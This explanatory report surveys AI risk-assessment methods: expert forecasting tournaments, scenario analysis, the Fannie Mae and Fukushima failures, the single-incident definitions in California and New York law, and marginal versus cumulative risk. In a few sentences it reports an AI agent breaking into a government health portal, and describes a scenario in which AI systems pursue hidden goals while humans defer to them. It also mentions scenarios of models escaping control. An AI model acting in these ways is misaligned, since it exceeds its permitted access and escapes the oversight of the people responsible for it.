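Readers can also mistake what a panel was asked. *Introducing LEAP* presents the first results of the Forecasting Research Institute's long-running panel of AI experts. The institute had to reword one result because the question had asked panellists to predict how other panellists would judge the future, not how likely that future was.

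### Testing experts on AI progress

The best evidence on expert judgment about AI comes from forecasting studies. Most were not strictly Delphi studies, but they test the judgment that Delphi relies on.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with what happened on four measures of AI ability. The first three test mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

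| Result that AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were surprised every time, and the better forecasters were surprised more.

Later forecasts repeated the pattern. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The institute's expert panel was less far off. Its median member gave a 60% chance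 that AI would solve such a problem, or help to, by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

AI progress can nearly reach a year-end forecast before the survey closes. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports an example from spring 2026. The panel forecast the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

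Some forecasts were accurate or slightly too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores predictions that 421 people made about a year ahead. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated progress on one coding test. But they expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. These volunteers followed AI closely and mostly expected fast progress, so they may have been better prepared than an average panel. They did best when they could extend a recent trend, and worse on effects in the wider world.

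### Two forecasts about biology

The most useful test for risk assessment is of a forecast about a specific danger. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments.

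Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The test is hard even for experts. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. An assessor who had recorded the 0.3% estimate as valid until 2030 would have been using the wrong figure soon after it was made.

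The same design also limited the damage, because the experts had said in advance how their estimate should change. They had also estimated how safeguards would change it. In a scenario where AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they put the risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies guarded against jailbreaks and the law made DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders.

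Experts can also overestimate risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with access to AI models would complete all three core tasks within eight weeks. Only 5.2% (about four people) did, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those who had only the internet. Even allowing for chance in such small numbers, a true success rate of 27% is very unlikely. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%.

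Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how well novices would do with it in a laboratory, so a developer can't correct its experts' estimates by always doubling or always halving them.

The results of the two studies also don't match well. Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave their estimates after o3 had passed the virology test, and their median for a similar epidemic in 2028 was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. The two groups were made up of different people and answered slightly different questions, but the comparison suggests that experts may raise their estimates more when they imagine a new ability than when it arrives.

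### Agreement, dissent and shared sources

Agreement is only strong evidence when experts reach it from different information. If most of a panel has read the same papers and used the same models, their errors will tend to point the same way, and averaging will not cancel them. Statisticians can express this as an effective panel size. When the errors of n equally good experts have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as accurate as that of this many independent experts:

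n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For a panel of 272 experts, a correlation of 0.1 gives an effective size of about ten, and a correlation of 0.5 gives two. Adding experts hardly helps, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation.

In the 2022 tournament, the median of the pooled forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than extending the current trend.

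Feedback between rounds can make this worse. An expert who learns that nearly everyone else chose a low number has good reason to move towards it if the others have separate evidence, but not if they all read the same article. Either way, the final figures show more agreement. A lone expert who has noticed something new may give in, or may hold out without affecting the median.

Such a dissenter is sometimes right. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict AI's recent advances in mathematics, and Todd notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Most bold forecasts are wrong, so a panel that followed every outlier would do badly. But a risk assessor has more reason than most to find out why someone disagrees, because missing a catastrophe usually does more harm than briefly investigating a false alarm.

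### Events that give no feedback

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Weather forecasters can become well calibrated because they learn every day whether they were right, but people forecasting AI catastrophes cannot get such regular feedback.

Waiting until 2030 will not do much to test the MIT panel's estimates either. If each of 18 catastrophes has a 10% chance of happening by then, the chance that none happens is 15% if the risks are independent and 90% if they coincide perfectly. Five years without any of them would therefore be compatible with both the panel's estimates and far lower ones.

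Accuracy on short-term questions has so far given assessors little basis for choosing between optimists and pessimists about long-term risk. In the 2022 tournament, 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute used them to check whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. This test is limited, since the tournament's most and least accurate groups were nearly equal in skill.

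### What better design can fix

The simplest way for organisers to close some of these gaps is to ask broad questions, such as "What could go wrong that is not on this list?", before fixing the categories. Many Delphi studies have started this way. It lets experts add a harm that the organiser overlooked, or object to the scale before anyone uses it, but it can't reveal a harm that no one on the panel has noticed.

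Reporting the whole spread of answers keeps dissenting views visible. MIT's *Delphi findings* page shows the distribution of the panel's answers across the five levels of harm for each risk, along with comments from experts. Even a full distribution can hide a split if it is an average, because a panel in which everyone says 10% has the same average as one in which half say 0% and half say 20%. The MIT team has published its data, so others can look for such splits.

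On some questions, the spread of forecasts has been more informative than the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters on the institute's panel expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by 2030. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025, so these forecasters were much closer than the panel's low median.

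Calibration weighting deals with differences in judgment. In the best-known version, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. They give ranges that they are, for example, 90% sure contain the truth. A well-calibrated expert should miss about two out of 20. An expert who misses ten is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated one would miss that many less than once in 100,000 tries. The organiser then gives the well-calibrated expert's answers much more weight, with extra credit for narrow ranges.

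Weighting experts by their performance on test questions works best when those questions resemble the real one, and with AI it is hard to know which questions do. Weights based on the 2022 benchmarks would have favoured specialists over superforecasters, while weights based on the laboratory trial would have favoured superforecasters. Weighting may also change the estimate little. The 15 people who best predicted the trial put the risk of an epidemic at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, a small difference given that the middle half of the group's answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

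New evidence can fix errors that come from shared sources, which weighting and extra rounds cannot. After Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the results of the trial and one another's predictions, the median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and the answers moved much closer together. Some of that agreement may have come from seeing the other forecasts, but the trial results were new to everyone in the group.

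Cross-impact analysis addresses dependence between events. Helmer, who had helped to create Delphi, developed it with Theodore Gordon in the 1960s. The organiser asks experts how likely each event is, and then how much more or less likely it would become if another event happened. Suppose two catastrophes each have a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 19%. If the experts think the first would raise the chance of the second to 50%, the chance of both is 5%, and the chance of at least one drops to 15%.

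Koessler and Schuett include the technique in their list for AI companies and cite a 2023 study by Kilian and colleagues that applied it to the future of AI. The technique's main drawback is the number of questions it requires. The MIT study's 24 risks form 276 pairs, and its experts already had a long survey to complete. Examining risks in pairs can also miss ways that three or more might combine.

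A quicker method is to ask the panel directly for the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes happens, and for the chance that several happen together. The answers would show whether the panel had something closer to 10% or 85% in mind. They would not explain how the risks are connected, and experts might answer the questions badly.

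## Scenario analysis and futures left out of the set

Scenario analysis combines many developments in one story so readers can see how they affect each other, whereas a Delphi panel usually rates risks one at a time. These stories can describe slow, tangled harms better than the other four methods can, but they cover only the futures a team chose to write.

### From driving forces to stories

The team starts with a question and a date, such as what AI might look like in 2030. It lists driving forces, which are trends or events that could change the answer, and keeps those that are important and uncertain. In a common version that Koessler and Schuett describe, the team takes the two most important forces, gives each two possible outcomes and combines them in a grid. For each cell, the team writes a story about how that future came about, then discusses which risks that future would create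 or worsen.

Suppose an AI company chooses the speed of progress and the number of leading developers.

| | A few developers | Many developers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Two companies cut safety testing to stay ahead, and one loses control of a model | Powerful models spread before defences are ready, and criminals use them |
| Slow progress | Everyone depends on one or two suppliers, which can raise prices or fail | Cheap, unreliable models are everywhere, along with fraud and bad advice |

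The exercise is useful because a company worried about fast progress may never have considered the bottom row. But the choice of axes leaves out many other futures. The grid doesn't separate war from peace, or public trust from backlash, and it has no cell for progress that is slow until 2028 and then suddenly speeds up. The team could add a war to one story, but readers would then see its effects in only one of the four worlds.

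Scenario writers can also easily overlook a harm that occurs in every cell, because they are looking for contrasts. For example, people might gradually stop making their own decisions in all four futures, so this harm would not help to distinguish them.

### The futures that nobody writes

Ten yes-or-no drivers have 1,024 possible combinations, and a team typically writes scenarios for four of them. The total exaggerates the gap, since many combinations make no sense and others are nearly the same. But even if the team ruled out 95% of them, about 51 would remain, and four scenarios would cover about 8% of those.

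GO-Science, the British government's science office, has published how it selected the scenarios in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which it wrote in 2023. Staff grouped 27 uncertainties into five drivers: capability, access, safety, use and international cooperation. Two extremes for each driver gave 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed implausible combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

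Other teams have started with more drivers. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, but CFG began with 25 candidate parameters, which would give more than 33 million combinations even with only two outcomes each.

GO-Science scored each of its futures from 1 to 5 on every driver. Two of the columns show what the selection left out.

| Scenario in the first set | Openness of access | Safety |
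|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 |

The open futures in the set are all unsafe and the closed ones all fairly safe. The link is plausible, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. But closed developers have safety failures too, as OpenAI did when its internal agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. One closed future includes a system too general to evaluate fully, but none has a low safety score. The updated set, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), filled this gap by cutting the safety score of its fastest future from 4 to 1. The most open future in the new set still has poor security.

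A team could look for such gaps with pairwise testing, which software engineers use when they can't test every combination of settings. Six well-chosen scenarios can cover every pair of outcomes for ten yes-or-no drivers, and twelve can cover every combination of three outcomes, provided the combinations make sense. GO-Science's original five drivers would also have needed six scenarios. The method improves coverage with little effort, but it can't add a driver that nobody listed.

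Someone who used scenario analysis perfectly could describe almost any single future, so the structural blind spot is in the set of scenarios. A set small enough for people to use must omit most futures, and the method includes no search for the omissions that matter. Koessler and Schuett note that the method gives no guidance on how to choose or combine driving forces, so the result depends heavily on who takes part.

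GO-Science partly makes up for this by suggesting that officials also test their plans against shocks, including the failure of policies they expect to work. Its first report listed "wildcards", radical outcomes considered possible but unlikely by 2030. Both give people a reason to look outside the main set of scenarios, but people still have to think of the shocks themselves.

### Worlds and risk scenarios

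The word "scenario" also has a narrower meaning in AI risk assessment. GO-Science's scenarios describe whole worlds several years ahead, while a risk scenario describes how a particular model could cause a particular harm. Jackson and colleagues treat risk scenarios as causal pathways from a hazard to a harm, so these scenarios are similar to threat models. The EU's Code of Practice requires this narrower kind of scenario.

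Koessler and Schuett suggest that companies also write emergency scenarios, such as someone leaking a model or a model escaping onto the internet. Staff would work out what could happen next and prepare a response. In practice, according to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't systematically list ways people could misuse their systems.

Risk scenarios for a single model and scenarios for the wider world can't replace each other. A company with good risk scenarios for its next model may not have asked what happens if three competitors release similar models. A government with five detailed scenarios of the world's future still can't use them to decide whether a company should release a particular model.

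### What prose can hold

In Take-Off, the fastest of the 2026 futures, a race between the United States and China leads developers to neglect safety. Companies give AI systems more and more authority. People nominally approve the big decisions, but they almost always accept the systems' recommendations, which they struggle to understand. The systems have hidden goals that nobody intended, and this deference gives them more room to pursue those goals.

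An attack chain would have to put these steps in a fixed order, even though each makes the others worse. A risk matrix would split them into separate risks, and no red team could recreate a world in which they all happen together. A written scenario can describe all of this in a few paragraphs. It can also describe gradual disempowerment, researchers' term for a slow loss of human influence without any single disaster.

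Prose can also describe quieter changes. In Slow Burn, the mildest of the new futures, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, and are less motivated to form relationships with other people.

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, is a single long narrative about a fictional company whose AI agents speed up its research, which produces better agents that speed it up further. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and did the same again. They later added a second, more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises. Writing this way forces people to explain how each stage follows from the one before, whereas a team can fill in the cells of a two-by-two grid without knowing how the world would get there.

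A scenario can describe a feedback loop without specifying its strength. "AI speeds up AI research" could mean research that is 10% faster or ten times faster, and these lead to very different risks.

### How the AI scenarios have fared

One wildcard in GO-Science's first set was "social dilution", in which people become less sociable because AI meets their social needs. Less than two and a half years later, a very similar change appeared in Slow Burn, the future with the least disruption. GO-Science had thought of the harm in time but misjudged how likely it was.

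The first set also included a scenario in which open-source developers surprised the big companies in the late 2020s with autonomous agents that could carry out long and complex tasks. Such agents actually came sooner, and largely from the big companies. GO-Science cites figures from the testing organisation METR showing that by February 2026, leading models could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a success rate of around 50%. In March 2024, the equivalent task length was about four minutes.

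The new set may become outdated just as quickly. In the Slow Burn scenario, AI is still poor at producing novel insights in 2030, but AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem three months after the set came out.

GO-Science describes its scenarios as tools for exploring uncertainty, not as predictions. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for "predictive accuracy", but acknowledged that their scenario was one of many possible futures. When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, though their median dates were somewhat later.

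*AI 2027* contains many claims that anyone could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. For instance, the best score on a coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the events described in the story were on schedule.

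The forecasters gave these grades themselves, but rival forecasters at FutureSearch, who had expected slower progress, wrote a year later that many of the specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

The forecasters' expectations changed more than the story did, moving towards later dates during 2025 and then back towards earlier ones. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

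In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which meant this part of the scenario had arrived five months early. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive statistical forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They now all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

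On this point, the story from 2025 did better than the model from August 2026. This is impressive, but it is one story by writers with unusual forecasting experience, and people remember it partly because it has done well. Koessler and Schuett, citing the international standard on risk assessment techniques, report little evidence that futures developed through scenario analysis occur.

### Detail and probability

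Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing but never makes it more likely. The chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of either one. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. They asked half of them how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other half how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but the invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension,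 so the longer story seemed more likely to them.

People make the error less often when they count cases. In another of the paper's experiments, 65% of participants made it when asked for percentages of men in a health survey, but only 25% did when asked how many men out of 100. A scenario team could therefore ask how many of 100 possible futures would match the whole story.

A set of scenarios will usually cover very few of the possible futures. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A danger can still be serious when any one detailed account of it is improbable, because many unlikely routes can add up to a large risk, as with the 100 unlikely accidents that a risk matrix would rate green.

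Most scenario sets don't include probabilities, so a reader may treat all the futures as equally likely or prepare for the most vivid. GO-Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its 2026 report, and Jackson and colleagues find few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic AI scenarios or comparing their importance. GO-Science's five futures can also overlap or turn into one another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. The report groups the futures into three broad paths, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off, and experts could more easily give probabilities for these.

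### Whether scenarios improve decisions

The usual reply to these criticisms is that scenarios exist to prepare people for decisions. The standard example is the oil company Shell. Its planners wrote about a possible oil shock shortly before the one in 1973, and many accounts credit this with helping Shell respond faster than its competitors. But this is one company, and nobody knows how it would have done without the scenarios.

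The experimental evidence is mixed. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) found that people who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reported an experiment in which the method improved management students' decisions and made them less sensitive to how a problem was worded.

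In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) asked experts to think through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. They found so many of them plausible that their probabilities added up to well over 100%. Scenarios therefore seem better at loosening fixed expectations than at helping people judge what is likely. None of these experiments tested whether organisations that use scenarios avoid more disasters.

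When the UK health department used the AI scenarios, it narrowed the set further. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only the three scenarios that fit this assumption. It extended these further into the future and discussed them with clinicians, regulators and others. Narrowing the set saved time but excluded Slow Burn, in which public opposition discourages the use of AI in healthcare. A health service that plans to rely on AI needs to know what it would do if that happened. GO-Science describes the exercise in detail but names no policy that changed because of it.

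### The mortgage stress tests

A stress test is a scenario with numbers that an organisation uses to calculate whether it would survive. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy or guarantee a large share of American mortgages, faced such a test from 2002. Their regulator required them to hold enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses combined with a large rise or fall in interest rates. The regulator based the losses on a real regional slump, using mortgages made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984.

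The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac looked very demanding. In a 2002 paper that Fannie Mae published, Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag put the chance of a shock as severe as the one in the test at less than one in 500,000. In July 2008 the regulator said that both companies had adequate capital. Two months later the government took control of them, and it eventually provided about $190 billion in support.

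Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, identified two main causes of the failure. The regulator had never updated its statistical model of how borrowers behave, although lending had changed a great deal, and its scenario assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

Both flaws lay mainly in how the regulator and Congress used the method. A nationwide housing crash is easy to write as a scenario, and the Federal Reserve's 2024 test for banks assumed that house prices would fall by 36%. But Congress had written the regional benchmark into law, which made it hard to change. A limit of the method itself made the mistake harder to notice, because passing the test showed only that the companies would survive the futures it included. The estimate of one in 500,000 did not reveal the mistake either, because it relied on data from before lending changed.

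### The tsunami at Fukushima

Engineers designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of the wave that a 1960 earthquake in Chile had sent to a nearby port. The main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. On 11 March 2011, a wave of roughly 14 to 15 metres flooded the site and disabled most of its backup power, and three reactors melted down.

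Like the mortgage test, the original assumption took its worst case from a limited history. But the plant's owner, TEPCO, had a better scenario long before the accident. In 2002 a Japanese government body warned that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that one near the plant could send water up to 15.7 metres above sea level. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the question further and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO reported the figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the wave.

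Somebody had written down almost exactly what later happened, so the failure was in how the scenario was used. It was probably easier to set aside as hypothetical because there was no agreed probability for it. Japanese courts have since disagreed about whether the managers were to blame, and the danger looks clearer in hindsight.

Acton and Hibbs (2012), in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, argued that TEPCO could have moved its emergency power supplies to higher ground or put them in watertight bunkers. TEPCO could have judged those steps worthwhile without believing a large tsunami was likely, as long as it believed that losing all power in one would be disastrous.

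## Cumulative harms and assessments built around single incidents

Before assessors can measure risk, they have to decide what to count, usually incidents, releases or models. A harm spread thinly across many of these can be missing from every individual assessment. Cumulative harms also have no single date, unlike the damage at Fukushima, which investigators could trace to a tsunami that struck on a particular afternoon.

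### What California and New York count

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish how they handle "catastrophic risk". The law's text, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

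New York's RAISE Act originally defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury for at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, replaced "critical harm" with California's definition, including its requirement that the harm come from a single incident. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

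A July 2025 draft of SB 53 was broader than the final version, covering damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Suppose an AI agent commits 20,000 thefts averaging $75,000 each, for a total of $1.5 billion. A lawyer could have added the thefts together as one scheme under the July wording, but under the final wording the result would depend on whether a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. Neither version would cover pupils who gradually lose the ability to write, since even the July draft also required a dangerous capability such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

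The Assembly Committee's September analysis doesn't explain why the extra words were cut, though it lists narrower definitions among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. It is clearer about the rest of the definition. An expert group had advised lawmakers to focus on risks beyond those society already accepts from older technology, such as search engines, so the committee chose abilities that used to require an expert.

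Hochul's main objection to the first New York bill was that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Tying duties to countable events makes them more specific. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These deadlines need a definite starting point, which a harm like a slow decline in writing skills doesn't have.

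Lawmakers knew that they were leaving slow harms out. The committee's analysis briefly mentions possible effects on jobs, inequality and democracy, which the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes. In *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast interview with Frazier and Rozenshtein, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, also separated the catastrophic risk in his bill from public concern about discrimination, lost jobs and mental health. The sponsors of the RAISE Act likewise presented it as a law about severe risks, in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

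A narrow law can still be good, and a wider one might not have passed, but the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk also limits what California will learn about AI harms. From 2027, the state's emergency services office must send lawmakers a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, which won't include slow harms. Each year, a state department will also recommend updates to the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but not to its definition of catastrophic risk.

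The EU's AI Act does not limit "systemic risk" to single incidents, but Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) point out in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Large-scale discrimination and false information may therefore fall outside the definition, because weaker models cause them too. They would judge systemic risk partly by whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals. They think the EU's older Digital Services Act, which covers risks to elections and users' well-being, identifies such risks better.

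### Twenty small increases

Assessments of marginal risk can miss accumulated risk even when every comparison with the baseline is accurate. For example, a company might release 20 models in a row, each adding 5% to the risk left by the one before.

| Release | Increase over the previous model | Total risk compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 1.05 times |
| 5th | 5% | 1.28 times |
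| 10th | 5% | 1.63 times |
| 15th | 5% | 2.08 times |
| 20th | 5% | 2.65 times |

A company that allowed each model to add at most 10% would approve all 20. If it applied the same limit to the total increase since the start, it would reject the second model, which brings that increase to 10.25%.

Imprecise tests make this worse. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to look for at least "substantial" increases in marginal risk, and defines substantial as greater than detectable. If a company's tests can detect only increases of 10% or more, none of the 20 steps counts as substantial. The paper warns that marginal risk can become a "slippery slope" and suggests comparing models with standard tools such as internet search, which don't get more dangerous with each release.

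Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023 technology, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one applies. With post-AI baselines, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that companies disclose their baseline, publish more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets too high.

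A pre-AI baseline also has problems. The further 2023 is in the past, the more analysts have to guess what criminals and defenders would be doing now without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates its no-AI baseline largely from historical rates and incident reports, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline because there was no AI to lose control of.

### Comparing with competitors

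Some companies also use their competitors' models as a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks did so in some form: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would do this only if doing so did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and would still keep stronger safeguards than the other developer.

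The reasoning is that one developer's safeguards do little good when a competitor's model lacks them. This holds fairly well for a rare and determined attacker, who will choose the weaker model, but poorly for accidents, which, as Williams and colleagues note, probably increase with the number of users. Suppose a small developer's model seriously harms one in 100,000 of its 10 million users each year, or 100 people, while a large developer's model harms one in a million of its 500 million users, or 500 people. If the large developer relaxed its safeguards to match the small one's, it could truthfully say that its model was no more dangerous than its competitor's. But its model would then harm 5,000 people a year, raising the total from 600 to 5,100.

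Companies also have little information about one another's safeguards, so they may lower their own by mistake. If several have the same rule, one careless release could lead many of them to lower their safeguards at once.

### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk is still a fair test of one developer's contribution. In the 20-release example, withdrawing the last model would reduce the total only from 2.65 to 2.53 times the starting level. If a different company had made that model, blaming that company for the whole increase would be unfair, and a regulator that did so would overestimate the effect of banning the model.

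Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Nobody knows the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic, but researchers can compare how novices perform with and without a model. For AI systems that replace an existing process, *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes measuring how the new system differs from the old one, because the correct outcome is often unknown or takes years to emerge.

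Other industries compare new systems with existing ones without letting risk gradually rise. Ziosi and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, under which a new system may add no more risk than the existing state of the art. None of the 20 models would pass this test, so the problem comes from combining a moving baseline with an allowance for small increases. Even GAMAB doesn't limit total risk, though, because twice as many equally safe trains will have about twice as many accidents.

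Marginal risk can also mislead when several developers could each cause the same disaster. An example in the forum discussion of *marginal risk is bs* has three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If any one developer dropped out, it would still be 96%, so each developer's marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points. A regulator who added up the three marginal risks would get 9.6%, even though disaster is almost certain. Developers can use marginal risk to decide whether holding back a model would help, but somebody else has to estimate the total risk.

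### Papers, jobs and dependence

Three current examples show how much of a cumulative harm a developer could record while assessing one model. In each, AI's share of the change is uncertain.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals publish them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap in response to AI and described a growing number of "thin papers of narrow scope". Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Doubling in two years takes growth of only about 3% a month, so the increase might not have looked alarming in any single month. Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, despite the cap.

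It is hard to prove how much of this growth AI caused. A 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues examined whether researchers post more papers after they start using language models. It counted the start as the first month in which software flagged one of a researcher's abstracts as AI-written. *Outcome-Triggered Treatment Timing and Spurious Event-Study Dynamics* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this method can find an increase where there is none. Suppose the software flags 10% of abstracts at random. A researcher who posts one paper in a month has a 10% chance of being flagged that month, and one who posts five has a 41% chance. The first flag therefore tends to come in a busy month, and the months before it, which by definition have no flags, tend to be quiet. AI may still have increased output.

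A developer could have recorded how many people used its model to write papers and how good the help was. Most of that use would have looked beneficial. The harm depended on how many papers were written with all models combined and how many the moderators could handle, and a developer testing one model had neither figure.

The evidence on jobs is even less settled. In November 2026, the labour-market research group Burning Glass Institute and a partner organisation reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. They attributed the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause. The size of the gap depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued.

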